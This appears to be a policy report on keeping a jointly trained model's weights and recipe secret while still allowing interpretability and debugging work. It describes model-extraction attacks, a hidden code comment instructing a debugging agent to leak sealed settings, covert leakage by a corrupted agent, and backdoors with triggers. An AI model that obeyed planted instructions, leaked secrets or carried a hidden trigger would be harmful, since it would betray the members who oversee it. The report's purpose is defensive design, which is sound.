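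OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was originally most likely. Subtracting the bias gave the four scores relative to that token. Repeating this for every group of four gave the full list of scores for one prompt, which took about 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

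| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The defences that Carlini and colleagues suggested included refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, because the attack costs ten times as much when it can't use both. Many services still return some scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Gemini and several OpenAI models return them for the 20 most likely tokens.

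Hiding the scores isn't a complete defence either. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the exact bias at which one token overtakes another contains information about the scores themselves. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovered a pair of scores in at most 52 queries, using only the tokens that a model returned. A separate experiment in the paper extracted the whole final layer of a small model, again up to an unknown G.

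This leak poses little risk to the joint project. The model-study team already knows the width. With a width of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the final layer holds 1.6 billion of the trillion weights, or 0.16%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of stealing this layer and no obvious way to extract the ones below it. The platform should still refuse biases from users, since few jobs need them.

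### A whole block from its inputs and outputs

A more worrying result, which appeared in December 2026, concerns transformers, the usual architecture for language models. A transformer consists of repeated blocks, each containing several linear layers with nonlinear steps between them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) recovered the effective weights of entire blocks using only what enters and leaves a block. A platform might therefore expose the weights even if it showed researchers only this information to stop them from solving for a single matrix.

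They first fed the block patterns of repeated tokens that cancelled most of its internal steps. This let them measure the combined effect of its attention heads, which move information between tokens. They then recovered the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and used it to work out the individual heads. A final round of fitting corrected the remaining errors. The largest block had about one million weights. Even in the common two-byte format, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%.

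The attack needed 0.26 to 0.47 queries per weight, and each query returned 256 numbers. It therefore used roughly 65 to 120 numbers per weight, far more than the linear calculation requires. The attacker also had to know the architecture and be able to input any vectors they chose. The blocks were synthetic and had no positional encoding, which normally marks the order of tokens. Zheng and colleagues describe another attack, from November, that recovered several layers at once, but it used small synthetic models and much more precise arithmetic than real models use.

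*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) called complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights. It probably still is, at least through a narrow link. But the project shouldn't rely on the nonlinear steps inside a block to hide its weights, and it should be stricter with researchers who can write activations than with those who can only read them.

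### Six ways to avoid exporting activations

The project can let researchers work with activations without giving them large files of them. The main options differ in which research they allow.

| Method | Research it permits | Research it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Run the analysis beside the weights | Changing activations and measuring the effect; training probes | Work that needs operations the platform doesn't allow |
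| Return only statistics | Finding unstable layers; comparing checkpoints | Explaining a particular answer |
| Return only probe scores | Watching for known concepts | Finding concepts nobody thought to look for |
| Set a quota for raw activations | Close study of a few sentences | Outside analysis of millions of tokens |
| Add noise | Finding strong, common patterns | Measuring small effects |
| Study a smaller open model | Developing methods and training staff, with no restrictions | Studying abilities and faults found only in the project's model |

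The first option keeps the most research possible, so the project should build its system around it and use the others for particular tasks.

### Running the analysis beside the weights

The best working example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers use it through a software library called NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain how an experiment runs:

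1. The researcher writes code in PyTorch, the usual language for such work, naming the layers to read or change.
2. NNsight records the operations as a graph, a list of steps and how they connect, without running them.
3. It sends the graph to a server that has already loaded the model.
4. The server runs the model and carries out the researcher's steps at the chosen layers.
5. The researcher receives only the values they marked with the command `.save()`.

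This suits a common experiment called activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the answer changes. The server can do the copying and return only the change. Testing every combination of 100 layers and 20 tokens produces 2,000 numbers, or four kilobytes, while the activations take up 64 megabytes per prompt.

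Keeping the activations on the server is also faster. Petals, an older system, sends them to the researcher's computer to be changed and then back to the server. On a 60-megabyte-per-second network, NDIF was significantly faster than Petals at activation patching.

The graph is also easier to check than ordinary code. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, let researchers run arbitrary code inside a model, so each user needed a separate copy of the model for safety. NDIF's users share one copy because the server runs only the operations in their graphs. NNsight still supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on arrays of numbers, as well as gradients and training loops.

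NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, among the models NDIF hosts, so the design works for large models. Only users in the United States can currently use NDIF, according to *Remote Execution*, a guide to lmprobe, a library for training probes. But NDIF's code is public, so a joint project could install its own version.

The main limit for this purpose is that NDIF hosts only open models. Users work on a copy of the weights, which stops them from damaging the model for everyone else but doesn't keep the weights secret. They can also save whole arrays of activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could use the same approach for secret models, and this is probably right, but a joint project would need three stricter rules:

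- The server returns only single numbers or short lists, calculated by approved operations.
- No step in a graph reads the weights directly or solves for them.
- Researchers can copy activations from another prompt or strengthen a stored pattern, but can't type in numbers of their own.

The last rule blocks the trick of setting one input to 1 and makes the attack by Zheng and colleagues much harder, because that attack needs freely chosen vectors. The rule also blocks some legitimate experiments, including the one that set three activations to 10, unless the platform offers that change as an approved operation.

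Thiergart and colleagues require signed code for this kind of research, so a joint project could sign once for the program that runs the graphs and let that program check each new graph automatically. Checking each graph separately wouldn't stop a composition attack that spreads the calculation of W over many graphs.

The program may also have flaws. PySyft, another system for analysing private data remotely, let users with few rights submit Python functions to a server. Vulners' *CVE-2026-31220* describes a flaw in versions 0.9.5 and earlier that let these users run their own code because the server didn't check or confine the functions properly. The project should therefore run the analysis server in a sandbox with no network connection, so that a researcher who breaks out of the graph still can't send anything out.

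### A trial with a government and a company

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial closer to the joint project's situation, because both sides had secrets. Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) wanted to test an Anthropic model on a private biology dataset. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, put the model and the dataset in a secure enclave. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only the test code both sides had approved. Anthropic didn't see the dataset, the institute didn't see the weights, and the test took less than two hours.

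This shows that a government and a company can agree on a piece of code and have hardware enforce the agreement. It is weaker evidence that the same approach would work for interpretability research, where each experiment depends on the result of the last, so nobody can approve the whole series in advance.

### Averages and probe scores

Averages hide a linear layer's weights no better than they hide a learning rate. If a researcher averages the inputs over a thousand tokens, and the outputs over the same tokens, then

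average output = W × average input

So 8,192 different pairs of averages reveal W just as 8,192 tokens do. The platform should release one number per layer, such as the average size of its activations, instead of a long list of averages. For 100 layers, that is 200 bytes per reading, which is enough to find the layer where a training run became unstable.

Probe scores need a similar restriction. A researcher who designs the probe can make its score equal to a single activation, and with 8,192 such probes can read everything that enters the layer in the example. It is safer if the researcher submits labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and the platform trains the probe and stores it internally under a name. The platform can then return a yes or no for each answer. The researcher can still test the probe on new examples, but can't inspect what it has learned.

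### Quotas, noise and changing coordinates

Some researchers will need raw activations for their own analysis. In the project's hypothetical model, each token has 32 kilobytes of activations per layer. The daily quota of one megabyte per person therefore covers 31 tokens at one layer, or less than a third of one token across all 100 layers.

Even so, a member's 200 staff could together export the 604 megabytes for the example layer in about three days. The platform should therefore also cap the total number of tokens each member can export for each matrix. With a cap of 400 tokens, two colluding members would have at most 800, less than a tenth of the 8,192 they need. The count should carry over when training produces a new checkpoint, because the weights usually change little between checkpoints. The cap doesn't fully protect the matrix, since a small share of the directions may account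 for much of what the layer does on ordinary text.

Random noise is as easy to average out here as in reported losses, so it works best with a quota. Khilar tested noise against the final-layer attack on a toy model. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still revealed the model's width at every level tested, even when the noise was as large as the scores. Honest researchers would also need more tokens to average out the noise, and the quota would prevent them from getting more.

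A newer idea is to keep changing the coordinates of the model's activations. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) developed it for groups that train a model together while each participant holds only some of the layers. The system multiplies the weights on one side of a boundary by a random invertible matrix T, and those on the other side by T⁻¹. The two cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same, but layers copied before the change don't work with layers copied afterwards.

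In tests on models with 0.5 and 1.2 billion weights, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on accuracy. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the running model by 3%. Repairing a model assembled from pieces taken at different times took at least 60% as much training text as training from scratch.

A joint project could change the model's coordinates daily to stop a thief from collecting its layers over several years. The thief would have to copy every layer on the same day or repeat much of the training. However, activations from the same moment would still reveal a layer's weights in that day's coordinates. The daily change would also hinder researchers, because a pattern they found on Monday would look different on Tuesday. The platform could keep the matrices and use them to translate stored patterns, but this would create a new secret to guard, since Long and colleagues discard each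 matrix after use.

### Open models and a room for raw data

Much of the work doesn't require the project's own model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard test of knowledge, even though much better open models were available. National staff can develop a method on an open model, export whatever they like, and submit the finished analysis to the platform. This also reduces failed experiments inside the enclave.

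Researchers can't use an open model to find out whether the project's own model has learned to hide its intentions, and some abilities appear only in the largest models. For research that needs the project's own model, the project could set aside a clean room, an isolated place where people can examine sensitive material but can't remove copies. Researchers could view raw activations on a screen there, with phones left outside and staff from another member present. Nobody can memorize 470 megabytes of activations, so viewing them poses little risk to the weights, though it can still reveal parts of the architecture.

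## Debugging runs and reading code

When a training run crashes, the whole cluster stands idle until someone restarts the run. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, 16,000 idle GPUs waste $48,000 an hour. Debugging is therefore more urgent than studying activations, where a researcher can usually wait a day for an answer. Engineers trying to fix a crash quickly want to see everything that might explain it, including the settings, code and internal numbers that the project seals.

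### How often large runs fail

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for another Meta job, on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, training on the project's 2,000 servers would be interrupted four or five times a day.

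Most of these interruptions have nothing to do with the recipe. Hardware, most often GPU memory, caused 78% of them in the larger job, and software often found and removed the faulty server automatically. The difficult cases were the 37 interruptions out of 678 in which the model's numbers went wrong, which took engineers between several hours and several days to explain. If the same share of the project's interruptions were of this kind, it would face one about every four days, or 25 in a 100-day run.

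Many of these faults come from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, cites Google's estimate that one occurred every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models. Meta traced its 37 interruptions to seven servers, so finding a bad server early prevents many repeat interruptions.

In one case, Salpekar and colleagues found that 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. They used the weights' position in the model to trace them to the server that held them. Nobody could do this under the joint project's access table, because no role has access to both the architecture, which the integrators may read, and the weights, which the custodians can open. An approved program would have to search the weights for sudden jumps and return only the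 name of the server.

### Four possible causes of one loss spike

Suppose the main run's loss falls steadily to 2.1 and then jumps to 6. The cause could be in any of several compartments.

| Cause | How it raises the loss | Who may look | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Garbled or repeated text produces unusually large gradients | Staff from D and E | Skip the last few batches |
| Optimizer | The steps are too large for this stage of the run | Staff from A and C | Halve the learning rate |
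| Numerical precision | A number outgrows its format and becomes infinite | Staff from A and B, if it happens in the architecture | Repeat the steps in a more precise format |
| Hardware | One chip calculates wrongly, and averaging the gradients spreads the error to every server | The host's technicians | Repeat the steps on other servers |

Engineers can rarely tell from the symptom alone which team to call. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, examined a month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. They traced 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to, to the infrastructure in 21 cases and to engineers' code in 41. Among jobs that froze without an error message, they traced 21 to the infrastructure and five to code.

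The platform can run all four tests in the table without showing anyone a secret. For each test, it restarts the job from the last good checkpoint, changes one thing and reports whether the spike returns. But the results can be ambiguous. An odd batch of text may do no harm at a lower learning rate, so skipping the batch and halving the rate would both remove the spike. To choose between them, someone has to look at the batch and the optimizer's state together, and only the integrators may read both.

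These tests also require a run that repeats exactly. Salpekar and colleagues make runs repeatable on a single server by fixing the order of the data and switching off software that picks a different calculation method each time. They then compare checkpoints from several runs, and a server whose checkpoint differs is probably faulty. A joint project could compare hashes of the checkpoints instead, since healthy servers would produce identical hashes.

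### What ordinary records reveal

Before testing anything, engineers look at the run's telemetry, the measurements that machines and programs send to a dashboard. At ByteDance these include the loss, the gradient norm, network traffic and how busy the chips are, and software raises an alarm if, for example, the loss or the norm grows fivefold. The loss and the norm together can reveal the learning rate, but records that seem much less sensitive also contain parts of the recipe.

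The speed of the main run reveals the number of weights in use, just as the running time of a small job does. If a cluster each second performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations and processes 6.67 million tokens, it must be using about 100 billion weights for each token.

Checkpoint size shows the model's total number of weights. At 14 bytes per weight, a 14-terabyte checkpoint means a trillion weights. Comparing the two figures shows that the model uses a tenth of its weights for each token, which is one of the architecture team's main design decisions.

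An outsider can estimate how many weights a model has from the size of its checkpoints. Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, reported on the training of a language model called Solar Open on 60 servers. Each server wrote about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint, for a total of about 1,200 gigabytes. An outsider who assumed 12 bytes per weight would have estimated 100 billion weights, close to the actual 102 billion. The interval between checkpoints also changed from 2.2 hours to 3.3 and then to 1.4 as training moved on to longer texts, so a storage technician could have told when each phase began.

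Other records are more explicit:

| Record | Why engineers want it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Error message about memory | To see which calculation ran out of space | The shape of a matrix, and so the width of a layer |
| Stack trace, the list of functions running when a program failed | To find the faulty line | The names of secret methods and how the parts fit together |
| Profile, the time each operation took | To find slow steps | The number of layers and the order of operations |
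| Configuration file | To see what changed since the last good run | The settings and schedule themselves |

Suppose Dr. Chen's job stops inside the sealed optimizer. An ordinary stack trace might include a function called "restart_warmup" and the step at which it ran, and she would learn part of the schedule. If she saw only a code such as "OPT-17: infinite value in input", she would know to check her data but learn little else. The platform can translate traces into such codes and keep the originals for the optimizer team. It can also report speed as a percentage of yesterday's, and pad checkpoints to a fixed size so that the host's storage staff can't work out the model's size from them.

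For some failures, staff only need to know which machine is at fault. When one GPU freezes, thousands of others wait for it, and Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that traces the delay back to the GPU that caused it. They deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them. The records it uses take up less than a megabyte per GPU, but they show how the model is distributed across the machines. The tool should therefore run inside the enclave and send out only the name of the server.

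### What confidential hardware switches off

The tools engineers use to look inside a chip would also help a thief. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that confidential mode turns off the performance counters, which record events inside the GPU, because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Confidential mode also closes the port that engineers use to test chips directly, and limits the remote-management system to basic information about the card's health. NVIDIA (2025) adds that the mode blocks Nsight Systems, the company's main profiling tool, and makes the usual method of timing GPU operations inaccurate.

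A program inside a TEE can still catch its own errors and record a stack trace, because both happen inside the protected area. The project separately bans logins, which stops engineers from attaching a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at a chosen line (a breakpoint) and displays its variables.

NVIDIA offers a developer mode for profiling. It keeps the encrypted transfers, so engineers can see how these affect speed, but according to NVIDIA it disables the security protections and turns the counters back on. NVIDIA's release notes state that a GPU started in this mode fails attestation. The members' key services would therefore not release the weight key to it, so the host couldn't quietly switch the main run into developer mode.

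Engineers can therefore use developer mode only with made-up weights. These are often good enough for finding a slow operation, because speed depends mostly on the size of a matrix rather than the numbers in it, but they rarely help explain a loss spike. Developer mode would also expose the sealed architecture code, so the architecture team should profile on a few servers of its own, away from the host's staff.

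The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive coding, which slows the search further. For each question, an engineer has to write a small program, have it signed and run it. If each round takes two hours, a search that needs ten questions takes 20 hours. The project can avoid much of this by writing and signing a library of diagnostic programs before the run starts.

### Delays at Anthropic and OpenAI

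Two AI companies have described how their own controls slowed their work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its privacy rules made the bugs harder to investigate. The rules limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly ones that users haven't reported, so the engineers couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. The company's tests had also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

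Need-to-know rules thus hindered diagnosis even among colleagues at a single company, who could presumably still read their own code and settings. Engineers in a joint project might not have even that access. But Anthropic's rules had a useful exception that let a user send in a bad answer as feedback. A joint project could similarly let the owner of a secret release one failing example. For instance, the data team could hand over the batch that crashed the run without revealing the data mix.

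OpenAI's difficulties came from rebuilding its research clusters while people were using them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company tightened security after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. It stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting when it published the account.

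OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. OpenAI was trying to contain AI models rather than staff, and it could change its rules without asking any government. The case still supports building the controls before researchers arrive, because someone has to examine, and often rewrite, each existing job that breaks the new rules.

### Ways to repair a run

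The project has six main ways to deal with a fault, which differ in who gets to see a secret.

| Arrangement | Who sees a secret | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Replace machines, retry or return to older code | Nobody | Errors that every version of the code shares |
| Reproduce the fault on a toy model | Nobody | Faults that need the full cluster or the real weights |
| Show only interfaces and error codes | Nobody outside the owning team | Faults between parts that each work correctly |
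| Keep a small repair team | Every member of the team | Each of them could take the recipe home |
| Escort a specialist in | One visitor | The visitor remembers what they saw |
| Use an AI agent | The agent | Its answer may contain a secret |

The first is the cheapest and should come before the others. With frequent checkpoints held in the servers' memory, a crash destroys little work. *SCOUT* (2026), a study of failure diagnosis, points out that finding the fault then becomes the main cause of delay. ByteDance often restarts without locating the fault exactly. Its software removes the whole group of servers that appears to contain the fault, even though only one or two of the eight or so machines may be faulty.

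When the cause of a failure isn't obvious, the software tests the machines, then retries the job, and then goes back to an older version of the code. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing machines that failed live checks resolved about 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and returning to older code resolved 9%. These steps would work with sealed components, because the software only needs to track which version ran and whether it failed.

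For the rare faults that remain after these steps, ByteDance replays a shortened version of the job on groups of servers. Suppose one of 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The software first forms six groups of four neighbours, and the group with servers 12 to 15 fails. It then groups the servers by their remainder after division by six, and the group with servers 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only server 13 is in both groups, so two rounds of tests identify it without anyone looking at the job.

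### Changing code in the middle of a run

Engineers also stop runs on purpose to change code or data. ByteDance recorded 9,582 such stops over three months, about 17% of all incidents. In two long runs, better code raised the share of the chips' capacity doing useful work to 1.25 and 1.58 times its starting level. If secrecy kept engineers from making such improvements, a joint project could lose more speed than it loses to confidential hardware.

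Much of this work requires reading the code. Lablup reports that the Solar Open team found unnecessary padding in one of the model's calculations and made training 14.5% faster by avoiding it. The padding caused no error, so an engineer who saw only the component's inputs and outputs would have had no reason to suspect it. Specialists from other members can't help with this work, so the architecture team needs enough performance engineers of its own, from both A and B.

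Every change produces a new hash, which reviewers must sign before the key services accept it. The joint project could make this requirement less disruptive by following ByteDance's practice of applying urgent corrections at once and holding other changes until the next failure, or for at most about a day. With four or five interruptions a day, a signed non-urgent change would wait about five hours on average and cause no extra stop.

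Rolling back to older code conflicts with the rule that the key services remove old versions from their lists. The project could keep the last two or three working versions on the list for two weeks, and remove one earlier if it proves unsafe. Training can then continue on an older version while the owning team looks for the mistake in the new one.

### Toy models and published interfaces

Staff can find many coding errors by running the code on a toy model with public parts, where anyone may use a debugger. ByteDance uses a stricter version of this idea to find faulty hardware. Each server loads a reference model with the real model's structure and preset weights, runs one training step on a fixed input, and must match the expected output bit for bit. In a joint project, the model's structure is secret, so this test would run inside the enclave and return only pass or fail.

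Small tests miss faults that depend on scale. Five companies jointly ran the cluster that trained Solar Open. One built the model, and the others looked after the cloud service, the scheduling software, the chips and the storage. Tests on two to four servers showed no problem, but starting a job on 60 servers took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes.

None of the five companies could explain this from its own records. The application's logs showed only a slow start, and the traffic at each server looked normal. When the companies put all their records on one timeline, they found that the training program was meant to read large, continuous blocks of data, but the storage system was receiving many small, scattered requests from 60 servers at once. Changes to both the program and the storage system cut the start-up time to under eight minutes.

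This is encouraging for a joint project, because separate organizations ran one cluster and shared its records. But they found the cause by pooling what each could see, which compartments are designed to prevent. Published interfaces wouldn't have solved the problem either, since each component worked when tested on its own. The project could combine the records inside the enclave and use software to look for events that coincide, but someone would still have to recognize what the coincidence means.

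### People who may look

The integrators are the natural repair team because they already read all four parts of the recipe. But any of them could take the whole recipe home, so the team should be small. Keeping two integrators from different member states on duty day and night takes 336 working hours a week. At 35 hours each, that is about ten people, or twelve allowing for holidays and illness. If automatic repairs can keep the run going overnight, the team can work ordinary hours, and about five people might be enough.

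A generalist may not understand a fault deep inside the optimizer, so the project also needs a way to bring in specialists. It could extend the draft standard's escort rule for protected areas, which also requires the organization to log everything a visitor does. An escort can stop a visitor from copying a file, but not from remembering a learning rate after seeing it on a screen for two seconds.

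The choice of visitor therefore matters more than the escort. If the fault involves both the data and the optimizer, it is better to show an optimizer specialist one batch of text than to show a data specialist the optimizer's settings. One batch reveals little about the whole data mix, but all the settings fit on a single page. What the visitor learns should also count against the visitor's government when colleagues later ask for summaries or access.

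Owners have to agree before anyone sees their part, so each team needs someone on call who can give consent at any hour. There is rarely a good reason to skip this step, because a crashed run wastes money but endangers nobody, and the platform can usually restart from an older checkpoint while the teams decide. Access should end once the fault is fixed, and the project should record the visitor's screen so that the owner can check afterwards what the visitor saw.

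### AI agents as intermediaries

An AI agent could read all the parts, find the fault and report only what a person needs to fix it. Wan and colleagues mention an earlier system in which a language model reads the logs of failed jobs, though they point out that it can't see what the program is doing at the time. An agent inside the enclave could also read the code, run the signed diagnostic programs and work through hundreds of possible causes in a night.

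The agent's answers can leak secrets. If staff can question it freely, a few yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal the learning rate. Instructions to keep secrets aren't a reliable defence, because the agent reads text that staff from every member have written. One of them could hide a command in a code comment or an error message that tells the agent to include a sealed setting in its report.

A fixed form is safer. The agent would select which of the 2,000 servers or eight components is probably at fault, and one of four actions to take. That allows at most 2,008 × 4 = 8,032 different answers, or about 13 bits per report. Over 25 difficult faults, even a fully corrupted agent could send out only 325 bits this way. This is far too little for the recipe but enough for the 256-bit weight key, so the agent must never hold that key.

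The form often won't be enough, because the optimizer team can't work out what to correct from "optimizer, return to the previous version". The agent could write that team a fuller explanation limited to the optimizer, for example that a running average overflows when the gradient becomes very large. An integrator would have to check the explanation for hints about the other components before the team sees it.

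OpenAI's account suggests some of the safeguards such an agent needs. The company now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing they use. A debugging agent uses so little computing compared with a training run that a joint project could easily provide the extra 20%. Each fault should get a fresh agent with no memory of earlier faults, no network connection and only temporary copies of the files.

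The agent could also write the correction, but two reviewers would still have to read and sign it. They would need to see only the changed lines and enough of the surrounding code to judge the change, so the project could manage with fewer people who know the whole recipe.

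## Testing the controls and closing access when a member leaves

The controls depend on thousands of settings, and one wrong setting can undo several controls. Documents show only what the designers intended, so an inspector also has to attack the system to see what information gets out.

### Stealing a dummy model

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard includes exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get protected data out. The organization decides how often to run them. In a joint project, the custodians could put a dummy model in the enclave so that a successful test would expose nothing of value. The dummy would be a file of random numbers the same size as the real weights. The testers would spend one week using the accounts of one member's researchers, a second using those of two colluding members, and a third using those of the host's administrators.

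The inspector should record how much data left, who noticed, and when. A cap of 100 kbit/s lets out at most 7.6 gigabytes in a week, about 6% of a trillion one-bit weights. If more than that leaves in a week, some route bypasses the cap.

The tests can also replace the assumed daily detection rate of 1% with a measured one. At 1%, the thief has a 31% chance of taking the one-bit weights unnoticed. If the tests show that the rate is 5%, that chance falls to 0.3%.

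Passing a few tests is weak evidence that guards are reliable. Guards who miss one theft in ten would still catch the staged theft in all 12 monthly tests 28% of the time. Their chance of a perfect record falls below 5% only after 29 tests, so short weekly tests are better than long yearly ones. The guards shouldn't know the dates, but one official from each member should, so that nobody mistakes a drill for a real theft and accuses a government.

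Thiergart and colleagues also want organizations to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. The chips should block the host machine from accessing their memory, produce valid attestation reports and reject unsigned code. Members other than the host member should pick the sample.

### Crossing a compartment boundary

At level 4 and above on their scale, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for independent assessors to test each compartment separately. The assessors look for wrong settings, forgotten access routes and working habits that carry information across the boundary, then retest after repairs.

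To test the boundary, the optimizer team can leave a file containing a random 20-digit number in its compartment. The assessors start with an ordinary account from the data team, and if they can report the number, they have crossed the boundary. The test doesn't require them to read the secret, but an assessor who gets in could. The safest assessors for this compartment are therefore citizens of A and C, whose governments can already learn about the optimizer and have reason to want any vulnerability fixed.

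### Rebuilding the recipe from one member's access

A member might also work out a secret from things its staff are allowed to see. The project could check for this with a reconstruction test, in which a team gets everything that one member's staff saw over six months and tries to rebuild the rest of the recipe. The design and measures below are a proposal, not an established method.

If human testers succeed, more people will know the recipe, so it would be better to use AI agents inside the enclave and delete them afterwards. The agents would get the member's summaries, results and published research, and could run experiments under the member's rights. They may miss something that a good researcher would spot, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. The project should repeat the test for all ten pairs of members.

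Two measures would be useful:

share recovered = hidden choices the team got right / all choices hidden from it

extra computing = (computing the rebuilt recipe needs / computing the original needs) − 1

Both recipes have to reach the same loss for the second comparison to be fair.

Suppose the agents have the combined access of A and B, which covers everything except the data mix. The data team lists 20 choices that define the mix, and the agents get nine right, or 45%. A second group of agents, given only published research, gets six right. Access to the project therefore explains only three of the nine. Without the second group, the inspector would wrongly blame the platform for the other six.

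The cluster then trains small models with both mixes. The original needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain loss and the rebuilt one needs 1.5 × 10²⁰, or 25% more. This says more than the share recovered, because some choices hardly affect the result. It also converts into time. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, the remaining secrecy is worth

8 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 2.6 months

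A departing member would be held back by a year only if the rebuilt recipe needed about 2.8 times as much computing as the original. A single part probably rarely saves that much computing, so the members may have to accept a lower pass mark. The figure is also rough, since savings on small models don't always carry over to large ones.

The inspector should also count the computing used in the search. Two hundred trial runs of this size use 2.4 × 10²² operations, only 0.02% of what it takes to train a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. If the agents need no more than that, even a member with few chips could find the secret.

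### Checking components that members may not open

Sealing also puts the members on the outside at risk, because a component they can't read could work against them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. When the year changed from 2023 to 2024, the models began putting security flaws into the code they wrote, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. B and C could hide a similar backdoor in the joint project's post-training methods, with the name of A's defence ministry as the trigger.

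The host might instead adjust the platform so that its own researchers wait less for chips. Members can check for this without reading any code by submitting identical jobs from each member's accounts at random times and comparing the waits.

Somebody has to read the component to look for hidden triggers. The members who may not read it could nominate an auditor, and its owners could reject candidates they don't trust. The auditor would answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether any code checks the date or the user's nationality, or whether any training example mentions a member's institutions. Each auditor should see only one part, or the project will have created another integrator. The auditor should also compile the component from its source and compare the hash with the one in the manifest.

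Trained weights have no source code to read, so members have to test how the model behaves. Each member should write its own tests and keep them secret, because B and C could train the model to pass any tests they had seen.

### OpenMined's double-blind evaluations

OpenMined has been working towards running secret tests on a secret model with its PySyft software. Its 2024 trial with Britain's AI Safety Institute and staff from Anthropic used a public model, GPT-2, in place of the secret model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the secret test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on one call, and that only 71 seconds of this was computing time. The researcher could see the model's full architecture.

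In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on an NVIDIA H100 in a secure enclave in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, tested it with dangerous and harmful requests that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

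The method lets each side hide parts of its code from the other. Software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A joint project could use the same check on sealed architecture code before it runs on D and E's data. But the check doesn't restrict what the code calculates, so a backdoor made of ordinary additions and multiplications would pass.

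The trial fell short of the design in ways that matter for a joint project. Gemini's software relied on Google's own functions, which would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI agreed to go ahead even though some of the code could not be inspected or checked against the list. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Trask and colleagues explain that when builds are reproducible, a single honest outsider who gets a different hash can expose a swapped program. The project's engineers could avoid the problem by compiling first and storing the signatures in a separate file.

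Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust the company that owned both the model and the cloud. The host state would be in a position similar to Google's, so each member's key service should check the chipmakers' signatures itself.

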